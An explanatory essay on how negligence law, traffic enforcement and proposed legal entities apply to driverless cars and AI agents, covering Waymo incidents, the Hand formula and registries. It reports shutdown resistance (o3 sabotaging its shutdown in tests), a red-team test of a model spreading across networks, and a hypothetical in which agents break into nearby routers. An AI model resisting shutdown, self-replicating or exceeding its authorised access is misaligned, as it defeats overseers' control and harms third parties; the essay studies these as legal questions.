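In the 1830s an English farmer named Menlove built a haystack close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyer argued that Menlove had honestly used his best judgement and should not have to pay for lacking "the highest order of intelligence." The court decided in 1837 that a test based on each person's own judgement would be too uncertain, and held Menlove to the care of a man of ordinary prudence.

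Courts adjust the standard of care for some people, comparing a child with other children of the same age and a surgeon with other surgeons. But they make few allowances for people who choose to do something dangerous. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver on her third lesson to the standard of a competent driver, and American courts generally hold a child who drives a car or a motorboat to the adult standard. No company has to put a driving system on the road, so a court that followed this pattern would make no allowance for the system being a machine.

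Negligence still requires that someone failed to take reasonable care. When a driverless car hits a cyclist, a court can ask whether the car drove as a reasonable driver would, or whether its developer took reasonable care in designing and testing it. The answers can differ, because a carefully designed and tested car can still drive worse than a reasonable driver would.

### One car and a million cars

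The best-known attempt to make reasonable care precise came from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving the ropes that held a row of barges in New York harbour when a barge loaded with flour broke loose. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible for the loss.

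Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Suppose an attendant costs $20 a day, and an unattended barge has a one in 1,000 chance each day of causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $50 a day, so the owner should pay for the attendant. If the chance were one in 5,000, the expected loss would be $10 a day, and the owner could reasonably leave the barge unattended.

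Suppose a driving system has a rare fault, and a fix would cost $1,000,000 to write and test and would prevent an expected $5 of harm per car. No reasonable person who owned only one such car would spend $1,000,000 to prevent $5 of harm. But a developer with a million identical cars would prevent an expected $5,000,000 of harm for the same cost, so it would be negligent not to make the fix. The developer's duty begins when it has more than 200,000 cars, because the expected harm prevented then exceeds the cost of the fix.

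The size of the fleet matters here only because software costs nothing to copy. If the fix were a $10 sensor that every car needed, the developer would have to spend $10,000,000 to prevent $5,000,000 of harm, so it would have no more reason to buy the sensors than the owner of one car would. A company that employs a million human drivers is usually in the same position, because it has to train each driver separately.

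A court that treats the car as a driver can therefore set the wrong standard. No human driver could reasonably be expected to spend $1,000,000 to fix a tiny flaw in their own driving, so a court that held the car to a human driver's standard would excuse the developer for leaving the same flaw in a million cars.

The formula also gives an odd result for small companies. A developer with 10,000 identical cars would have to spend $1,000,000 to prevent only $50,000 of harm, so the formula does not require it to fix the fault. A person injured by one of its cars may then have no claim, even though the same accident with a larger company's car would have led to compensation. One answer is that taking the cars off the road is also a precaution, so a court can ask whether 10,000 cars are useful enough to justify the harm they do. In practice, judges rarely ask jurors to apply the formula, and usually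 tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

### When a human is the wrong comparison

Suppose a child steps into the road 25 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. A human driver takes about 1.5 seconds to react, and the car covers 20 metres in that time. The driver brakes over the last five metres, and the car hits the child at about 23 miles per hour. A driving system that reacts in 0.3 seconds would stop the car after about 17 metres. If the system braked as late as a human, the car would hit the child at the same speed, and a court that compared the system with a reasonable human would find nothing wrong.

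Courts could partly solve this by extending a rule they apply to people with unusual skill, who are expected to use that skill. A system that normally reacts in 0.3 seconds would be expected to react that quickly. However, a developer whose system was only as good as a human would then escape liability for an accident that the developer of a better system would have to pay for.

On 23 January 2026 a car operated by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry and recorded one injury. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under six before it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo's comparison is a good answer to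 the claim that the car reacted badly, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school when children were arriving, which a reasonable driver would also have considered.

A comparison with humans can also be too strict, because software makes mistakes that almost no human would make. In October 2023 a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car stopped and then drove on, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In December 2025 a power cut in the same city put traffic signals out of action. Most human drivers know how to cross a junction when the lights are out, but Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times.

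Nobody would excuse the dragging just because such things are hard for computers. The comparison with a human driver becomes too strict when a court applies it to each accident separately and correcting one kind of mistake would cause another. A system that brakes more readily for anything that might be a person will also brake more often for things that aren't, and the cars behind may hit it. NHTSA investigated Cruise for this kind of hard braking in 2023. A court could find the system negligent for braking too readily in one case and too late in the next, even if no possible setting would have avoided both accidents.

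### The reasonable algorithm and the reasonable robot

Chagal-Feferkorn (2019), in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, looked for a way to decide which systems courts should judge as products and which by whether they acted reasonably. Chagal-Feferkorn prefers to ask whether the reasons for having product liability apply to the system, rather than how autonomous it is, because people use "autonomy" to mean many different things. Current law can treat similar accidents very differently. If a doctor and a medical algorithm make the same wrong diagnosis, a court judges the doctor by the standards of reasonable doctors but usually treats the algorithm as a tool.

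Chagal-Feferkorn later proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard, which would account for the ways algorithms are stronger and weaker than people. It is meant to serve the usual aims of accident law without discouraging companies from developing useful systems. The radiology program that suddenly performs only as well as an average radiologist would be easier to fault under this standard than under a purely human one.

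The main difficulty with judging whether an algorithm acted reasonably is finding something to compare it with. There are millions of human drivers, and jurors have a good idea of how an ordinary one behaves. Few companies run driverless taxis in the United States, and Waymo is by far the largest, so a court might end up comparing Waymo with itself. It could instead compare the system's accident rate with the combined rate of everyone who does the same job, human or machine, but it would learn little from that about whether anyone was at fault in a particular accident. It is also unclear what judging the algorithm's reasonableness adds to judging its developer's. If the developer did everything it could, calling the algorithm unreasonable is a way to make the developer pay without fault.

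Abbott (2018), a law professor, argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that manufacturers are probably strictly liable under current law for harm their autonomous machines cause, and that this could discourage people from adopting machines that are safer than humans. Abbott proposes that a manufacturer be liable only for negligence if it proves that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then examine what the machine did rather than how the manufacturer designed it, much as it would with a human defendant.

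Whether strict liability discourages safer machines depends on how much safer they are. Suppose an average human driver causes $1,000 of injuries a year and has to pay for $700 of them, because the rest were nobody's fault. If a driverless car causes $200 of injuries, its manufacturer can pay for all of them, add $200 a year to the price, and still save the owner money on insurance. If the car causes $800 of injuries, the manufacturer would have to charge more than the owner saves, even though the car is safer. Abbott's argument works only when the car is safer than a human driver but causes more injuries than that driver would have to pay for. His proposal would also leave injured people with nothing when the car had driven reasonably.

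Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would also have courts judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. A driver who hit a cyclist in poor light could be liable even if no human could have seen the cyclist in time, just as Menlove was liable despite doing his best. Hand took a similar view of new technology in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. He held the tugs' owners responsible even though few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

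Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both comparisons. It requires the government to set safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers," and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and the Act generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for what the car does while driving itself. Most of the system is not yet in operation.

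### When software counts as the driver

American law has called software a driver for about a decade. In 2015 Google was designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and asked NHTSA how to apply federal equipment standards that referred to a "driver." The agency's chief counsel replied in February 2016 that the self-driving system would be the driver for this car. If no occupant could drive, he wrote, it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was doing the driving.

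The letter interpreted equipment standards and gave the system no duties. Calling the software a driver also did not help Google comply with a standard that required a foot control for the brakes, so the company would have needed an exemption or a new rule.

Several states made similar changes to their traffic laws:

- In Michigan (2016) and Florida (2019), the automated driving system itself counts as the operator when it is in use.
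- In Texas (2017), the operator is the owner of the automated driving system.
- In North Carolina (2017), the registered owner of a fully autonomous vehicle is responsible for its moving violations.

The Michigan and Florida laws are the closest laws in force to O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for legal actors, because they treat software as the party that obeys or breaks traffic law. But they mainly remove an obstacle for companies, since a car with nobody at the wheel might otherwise be illegal simply because traffic laws assume a driver. The software has no money for a fine, so a state still has to find a person or company to pay, and Texas and North Carolina chose the owner.

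A lawsuit in California came close to testing whether a car can be negligent. In December 2017 Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle in San Francisco beside a Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise was testing with a human backup driver. The Bolt began to change lanes, then moved back, and the two vehicles collided. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, Nilsson claimed that the car itself had driven negligently, as he might have claimed about a human driver, rather than that it had a defect.

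General Motors admitted in its formal answer that the Bolt had to use reasonable care in driving, but denied that it had failed to do so. The admission was surprising because a car can't owe anyone a legal duty under ordinary tort law. It may have helped the company, since Nilsson would have had to show that the car drove badly, and the company could answer that he had moved into its path. The case settled in 2018, so no court decided whether the car had been negligent or whether a car can be.

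### A car that police could not ticket

Early on Saturday 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found nobody inside to ticket. The department explained that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'," according to Newsday.

The problem was in California's procedure for tickets. A San Bruno sergeant, quoted in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, said that officers could cite only human drivers for moving violations. The rule makes sense for ordinary cars because it punishes the driver rather than the owner. California had a possible defendant, since its vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle with an empty driver's seat as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage," which would most naturally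 mean Waymo. But officers had no way to ticket that person.

California had already passed a law to deal with this, but it was not yet in operation. An early draft, the California Legislature's *CA AB1777*, would have required police to cite the manufacturer for the violation. The version that became law in 2024 replaced the citation with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." Under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, an officer who sees a violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it.

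Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, the Miami Herald reported. If an officer thinks the car put somebody in clear danger, the manufacturer has only 24 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV. But according to the California State Assembly paper, the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a person who gets a traffic ticket has to pay a fine and can eventually lose their licence. It was also unclear, according to the paper, what the DMV would do with a notice or how police could check that the company had passed it on.

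Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, doubts that a fine would have achieved much. He said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that a ticket for several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company," so a record of violations might be as useful if somebody acts on it.

San Francisco's parking tickets support his argument. Police and parking officers can ticket an empty car, so the lack of a driver didn't prevent enforcement. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and paid $957,008 in fines. It received about 11 tickets a day in 2025 and about 21 a day in 2026. The increase may reflect Waymo's growing service rather than worse parking, but the fines clearly didn't stop the illegal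 parking.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Every school bus in Austin, Texas, has cameras that record cars driving past, and police review the video and send a ticket to the car's registered owner. Because the ticket goes to the owner, Texas avoided San Bruno's problem, and Waymo received the tickets.

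On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district complained in a letter, which NHTSA published, that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. The district said that five of those passes happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that new software had fixed the problem. In one of the 19, a Waymo drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

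According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

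Waymo first saw one of its cars pass a school bus illegally on 22 September. Its engineers worked out the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company's safety board compared the problem with how often human drivers do the same, and still decided on a formal recall. Waymo knew of 12 tickets but no collisions connected with the fault. The five passes that the district complained of don't prove that the update failed, because it took 12 days to reach every car and the cars involved may not have had it yet.

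The later illegal passes of school buses are harder to explain. Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, including new violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* later reported 25 violations and a fine of $300 each, so Waymo's fines would have totaled about $7,500.

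Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police department, acknowledged that Waymo's 24 violations looked small compared with the more than 7,000 the department had issued to all drivers. But he said that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, while Waymo kept getting them.

The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars covered about two million miles a week across the country, which would take an average American driver about 150 years. A person who drove that much would probably get more than one ticket. Many of the ticketed humans might also never have been caught again, even without a fine. It would be fairer to count violations per stopped bus. Waymo received about a third of 1% of Austin's tickets, so it did worse than human drivers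 if its cars made up less than that share of the traffic that met those buses.

Pickford's point is stronger as a criticism of the update. Unlike a ticket, which can change only its recipient's behaviour, an update changes every car at once. If the update had worked fully, Waymo should have done better than 98%. Waymo replied that its performance had materially improved, and that its vehicles had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did.

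The violation on 12 January shows how hard it can be to say who made the mistake. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a question to a human assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. A court that treated the software as the driver would find that it had stopped correctly, asked for help and followed bad advice. If the car had hit a child, the assistant's negligence would have been easier to prove than the car's, and the assistant's employer would probably have had to pay under ordinary vicarious liability.

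The Hand formula doesn't explain why this mattered so much. Other vehicles killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, or 3.6 a year, according to NHTSA figures quoted by FOX 7 Austin. An annual survey by state school transport directors suggests that drivers pass stopped buses illegally around 40 million times a year. If a life is worth $13 million, roughly the figure American transport officials use, the average illegal pass causes a little over $1 in expected deaths, and twenty-four cause less than $30. A pass with a student in the road is far more dangerous than average, but it would still be hard to justify spending much to prevent these passes on this basis.

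Texas law requires drivers to stop for the bus rather than make this calculation themselves. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if someone is hurt as a result. A fixed rule is much easier than reasonable care to apply to software, because nobody needs to decide whether to compare the car with a human, another algorithm or a fleet.

### Restricting the whole fleet

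On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had found happened after Waymo said every car had the update. NHTSA will look for the cause of these later incidents and has made no finding yet. Waymo says it has had no school bus tickets since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

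California's new rules give its DMV better ways to regulate driverless-car companies than traffic tickets. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it rarely did. Now it can also limit how many cars a company runs, when they operate and what kinds of road they use. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the problem. The DMV had tried something similar in August 2023, when Cruise agreed to halve its fleet after a series of incidents, including a collision with a fire engine. Two months later, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV took away the company's permit, and General Motors eventually closed the taxi service.

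Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall in June after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to further incidents of the same kind. The state would not ban all human drivers from freeways because a few had driven into roadworks, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake by one is evidence about the rest. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere in the United States. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports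 that the company had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's ban did not apply.

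## Copies, and the question of who is bound

California could ban Waymo from its freeways without deciding which car was to blame, because every car ran the same software for the same company. Most AI agents are harder to identify. Several copies may share one job with agents from other companies, and all of them may have stopped running before anyone complains. A court can enforce a legal duty only if whoever owes it still exists and is still the same entity.

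### A crime on the home network

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes." Claude 6.1-Agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult a service that runs on OpenAI's GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap agents based on Qwen, an open Chinese model, examines the user's router and looks for nearby access points. Amazon's Alexa, which runs the user's home devices, coordinates with the group. Twenty minutes later it reports that the connection can be 60% better, and the user declines to look at the technical details.

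Three months later, two FBI agents visit the user. The home network has been using nearby networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. One or more of the AI agents had found a weakness in the routers and entered the default passwords, which the FBI treats as the federal crime of unauthorised access. The user asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an AI-run network mapping service, and something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the connections. MeshBoost says its AIs only pass on users' data. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims whatever called itself Claude.

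A court that wanted to hold an AI system responsible would have to decide exactly what to hold responsible. A sensible choice would be something the court can find and can punish in a way that affects whatever acts next and spares the innocent.

The court could treat the model as the offender and order Anthropic to stop running Claude 6.1. The model is easy to find because one company made it, and the order would affect every later copy because they all start from the same file. But it would also cut off everyone else who uses Claude 6.1, and it would leave GPT-7 and Qwen running. A ban on Qwen would achieve even less, since anyone can download an open model and keep a copy. The Waymo ban avoided these problems because all the cars did the same job, whereas copies of Claude do millions of different ones.

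The instance that entered the password is the closest match to a human culprit, and punishing it would hurt nobody else. But it stopped running long before the FBI arrived, so deleting it would change nothing, and the next instance would have no memory of the punishment. Investigators might not even identify the right instance, because their only clue is a name the agent gave itself.

Another option is to hold the whole group responsible, since its members worked together as conspirators might. But the group had no name or address and broke up when the job was done, and some of its members only measured the connection speed. Arbel and colleagues also consider a version in which a stranger has told GPT-7 to build a network of hijacked computers, and its Qwen helpers trick an innocent Claude. Punishing the group would then punish Claude too.

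The user's account is easy to find because it has a name and a payment card attached. Closing it would stop the user's next agent, at least until the user opened another account. The operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agents, is more likely to last and to have money. But the operator here could be MeshBoost, Anthropic or the user, who only tapped "Yes."

### Deletion, merging and retraining

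If one copy of Claude signs the user up for a year of MeshBoost at $20 a month and then stops running, someone still has to pay for the remaining months. A human or a company can usually be held to the contract. Blycha and colleagues cite an Australian statute under which a contract between automated systems is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each step. Who is bound depends on evidence of the arrangement under which the system acted, and that evidence may have disappeared with the agent.

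Agents can also merge, for example when one takes over the notes and memory of two others. If one of those two had deceived a customer, it is unclear whether the merged agent should be held responsible. Under company law, when two companies merge, the surviving company generally takes on the debts of both. Courts can apply that rule because companies have to file documents when they merge, but agents that share notes may leave no public record.

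Arbel and colleagues compare gradual changes in an AI agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew eventually replaces every plank. A developer may update the agent's model, rewrite its instructions and clear its memory until nothing of the original remains. A human who reforms in prison is still the person the court sentenced. Punishing an AI agent may only need to reform it, so if retraining removes the fault, penalising the new version would achieve little. The victim still needs compensation, however, and it has to come from a party that still exists after the retraining.

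### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems that a court would face in the home-network case. The first, "thin" identity, is connecting everything an AI agent does to a human who may have to answer for it. Banks similarly check who their customers are so that investigators can trace money. This is difficult with AI agents because copying one is far easier than stealing a human identity. Even people who mean no harm have a reason to prefer untraceable agents, since they won't be taken to court over what those agents do.

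An accurate record may also lead to several people. The user gives the agent a task, but a provider has written its standing instructions and a developer has trained it. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" of AI agents, but would adapt that law rather than abandon it.

"Thick" identity means working out which AI entities make up a single agent with stable goals of its own, so that the law can penalise that agent directly. Arbel and colleagues think this is necessary because humans can't supervise everything their agents do. They imagine a legal system in which only Walmart is liable when one of its employees murders people. Walmart can't watch every employee all the time, but the employee can easily choose not to kill anyone. Similarly, a user who had to check every decision of eighteen Claudes would lose most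 of the benefit of using them.

A penalty deters an agent only if it affects something the agent is trying to achieve. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a case where Anna always gets blamed for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both. By this reasoning, eighteen Claudes would be eighteen agents if each cared only about its own success, but one agent if they would happily sacrifice one for the rest.

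Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models care about their copies, citing tests by Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI. In those tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers' instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself." Models that already resisted did so more often after reading that no other copy of them existed. But the models may only have been reacting to the wording, as Gemma did when researchers renamed two parameters, and a court could hardly base a penalty on a preference that changes with the prompt.

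The same uncertainty affects promises to AI systems. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that make up each model, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. That commitment could reassure a model that identifies with its weights, but not one that identifies with its current conversation.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, because nobody can yet read an AI agent's goals reliably. Agents would sort themselves into stable units within this structure. Identifiable humans would own each A-corp, but AI agents would run it, and it could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) compares this to the invention of the corporation, which let people sue a registered name when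 businesses had become too sprawling for anyone to identify who was responsible. An ordinary Delaware corporation could not work this way because its directors must be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software.

An A-corp would act only through a digital certificate. Its owner would give a secret key to an AI manager, and anything the manager signed with it would count as the A-corp's act. The manager could issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might be able to read the network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. GPT-7 could read the settings and give advice, and the Qwen agents could only list nearby routers.

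A public registry would hold a matching key for each A-corp, so a bank or shop could check a token in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks that a website is genuine. The bank would not need to know whether it was dealing with the same copy as yesterday. The A-corp would still owe MeshBoost its $20 in month seven, whatever had happened to the copy that signed up. If an agent did something illegal with a token, investigators could trace the token to the A-corp and its human owner.

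But the break-in needed no token. The contractor's router required a password, and Arbel and colleagues say an A-corp has legally acted only if an agent used its certificate. Many other wrongs against strangers need no signature either, such as flying a drone through a window. A court would need another rule making an A-corp responsible for whatever its agents did, signed or not, and would then have to work out whose agents they were. Arbel and colleagues eventually want the law to require agents that act in public to do so through an A-corp. That would make unsigned acts illegal, but it would not help anyone trace them.

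The A-corp also leaves a version of the Walmart problem unsolved. An employee who commits murder goes to prison whatever happens to Walmart, but the individual agents inside an A-corp have no legal identity, so only the manager can discipline one that goes rogue. The manager could cancel the agent's token far faster than a court could act, but the agent might already have done the harm.

### Whether scarcity would make these companies coherent

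Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop stable goals because of what they call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that breaks the law can lose both. Managers would therefore share control only with agents whose goals match their own.

Suppose one Claude controls an A-corp and is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul, while another is instructed to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second look up car prices to the airport, since both trips need a car, but it would not let the second buy the tickets. An A-corp whose manager trusted the wrong agents would waste its money and fail, so the surviving A-corps would mostly be those whose managers shared the same goals.

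Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal incentives change, to answer readers who doubt that penalties would affect software. The simulation is good evidence that models can respond to penalties, but weaker evidence that an agent would think about penalties during an ordinary job, when nobody had just drawn its attention to them.

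A more serious difficulty is that money matters to an agent only while it still has something to do. The thesis works best for an agent that runs a warehouse for years. An agent with one twenty-minute job would lose nothing if a court fined its A-corp three months later. Its manager would have to supervise it, and would face the same problem as a human user, though an AI manager could check far more of its work.

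The agents would not own the money either. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a human owner who disliked an AI manager's goals could take out all the assets and close the A-corp. They suggest that owners might instead let successful managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Without this arrangement, a fine would mostly take money that the owner could have withdrawn at any time.

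Market competition removes companies that waste money, but not necessarily companies that break the law. An A-corp that ran a profitable fraud without getting caught would survive, and its agents could all agree on the fraud. Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar whom Arbel and colleagues cite, argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

The thesis also assumes that agents have to buy what they need. Arbel and colleagues compare a model that has secretly copied itself onto the internet to DNA in a test tube, because it can do nothing without computing power and sellers would prefer to deal with A-corps. But a model might steal computing power instead. Blycha and colleagues describe an October 2026 report in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested whether an openly available model could spread across a network of eight computers. It reached all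 eight in four of five trials. The researchers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the test is weak evidence about well-defended networks. Each generation left notes for the next, which helped raise the rate at which later generations got the model running on new hardware from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

Arbel and colleagues also consider an agent that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They argue that courts could seize its A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would help stop the agent because they profit from an orderly legal system. But seizure works only if somebody notices in time, and the other A-corps might be little help if the same model ran most of them. Arbel and colleagues also address the worry that A-corps could come to own much of the economy. They reply that a few AI companies might otherwise take the profits, and that governments could tax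 A-corps and redistribute the money.

Desai and Riedl (2026) think it is a mistake to start from rules made for humans and impose them on software. They argue that ordinary software architecture can discipline AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. Their main example is the division between a client, which makes a request, and a server, which responds to it. A bank's server can refuse any payment over $100, whatever the agent is trying to do. An A-corp's tokens rely on much the same control, so a business could get much of the protection without creating a company. The company would mainly provide someone to sue when the controls failed, as they did on the contractor's router.

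### Making a new identity expensive

Human offenders usually can't become someone else, because changing one's body and social relationships to escape a penalty is hard. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty "identity friction." An AI agent could clone itself and get new credentials, much as some dishonest businesses use "phoenix companies" to abandon their debts in one company and start again in another. Leibo and colleagues conclude that any system for holding AI agents accountable has to create this friction artificially.

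Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding an A-corp to discourage agents from creating one for every job. Whether it does depends on the amount, since a $500 fee would not have stopped the phishing agent that took $400,000.

Lawsuits against ships and other objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), don't face this problem, because a ship or a cask can't copy itself and leave. Alexander and colleagues also point out that these suits settle who is entitled to the object, not whether it is to blame.

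Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to restore the friction. An "individualist" system would give each agent a permanent identifier, and perhaps require a deposit, forfeited for misconduct. Only the wrongdoer would lose its registration, so similar agents could keep operating. A "relational" system would identify an agent by its supervisor, its colleagues and the agent that created it. After the break-in, the supervising Claude might lose some of its powers, and later agents from the same source would face closer checks. The relational system would be harder to evade, because a new copy would inherit its creator's reputation. It would also burden agents that had done nothing wrong, and therefore the people who use them. That may be acceptable for a group like the one in the home-network story, where nobody can tell which member was responsible.

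### What a register would record

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that most AI governance work focuses on what the rules should be and neglects the institutions needed to make them work, such as a register of autonomous agents. AI Frontiers warns that the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents does not yet exist. Most current proposals aim at thin identity but differ in what they would register.

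The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems and their providers. Blycha and colleagues point out that it doesn't govern what a system does while running and probably leaves out most agents. Estonia wants to record whom an agent represents. In June 2026 its prime minister backed "AI ID codes," which would let an AI act for a person or company within clear limits that others could verify, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A draft law in Vietnam would link the electronic identity of software to its owner. In the United States, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that the proposed AI AGENT Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify standards for authentication between agents and online platforms.

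Blycha and colleagues propose registering each copy of an AI agent. Before an agent could act, it would need an entry naming the human or company behind it, and each copy it made would get an entry under that one. Cancelling the original agent's authority would also cancel the authority of all its copies. Banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, so an agent whose owner had died or disappeared could not keep trading. The company Nooriam developed and maintains the protocols for this system, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

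Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, prefers a voluntary, three-level registration scheme. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, standard registration would add legal protections as an incentive, and full registration would require a bond. Werbach expects the information from registration to support an insurance market that would sustain the scheme without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because accident victims don't choose which agent they deal with, and some customers would rather not know who is behind an agent. They would require agents to show credentials and businesses to check those credentials.

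In *A critical and timely question*, Dyson supports a private version. An organisation called ACF has applied to run the .agent internet domain and would set rules for anyone who used it, including "Know Your Agent" checks. Dyson describes this as a system for "honorable" public-facing agents and accepts that it won't deal with every danger. The agent in the home-network story, which called itself build 3847.20b, would have had no reason to join.

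A strict register would also create demand for human names to put on it. Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people might sell their credentials to AI agents, and suggest making the credentials non-transferable. But someone could still take a monthly fee to register an agent they know nothing about. A victim could then trace the agent to a human who had no control over it and might have no money.

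## What changes when one system acts millions of times

Even if a register let courts trace every AI agent to an owner, courts would still have to cope with how much the agents do. Many legal rules are tolerable only because people can do a limited number of things in a day and make different mistakes. A rule that works for a single act by an AI system can fail when copies of the system repeat that act a million times.

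### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses copies of one AI system to check a million prescriptions a year, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that harms the patient. On average, these mistakes will harm 100 patients a year. How much that number varies from year to year depends on whether the mistakes happen separately or together.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, r, between one check and another. If r is 0, a mistake in one check is no evidence of a mistake in any other. If r is 1, either every check goes wrong or none does. For N checks, each with a chance p of causing harm, the variance of the total number of harms is:

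Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

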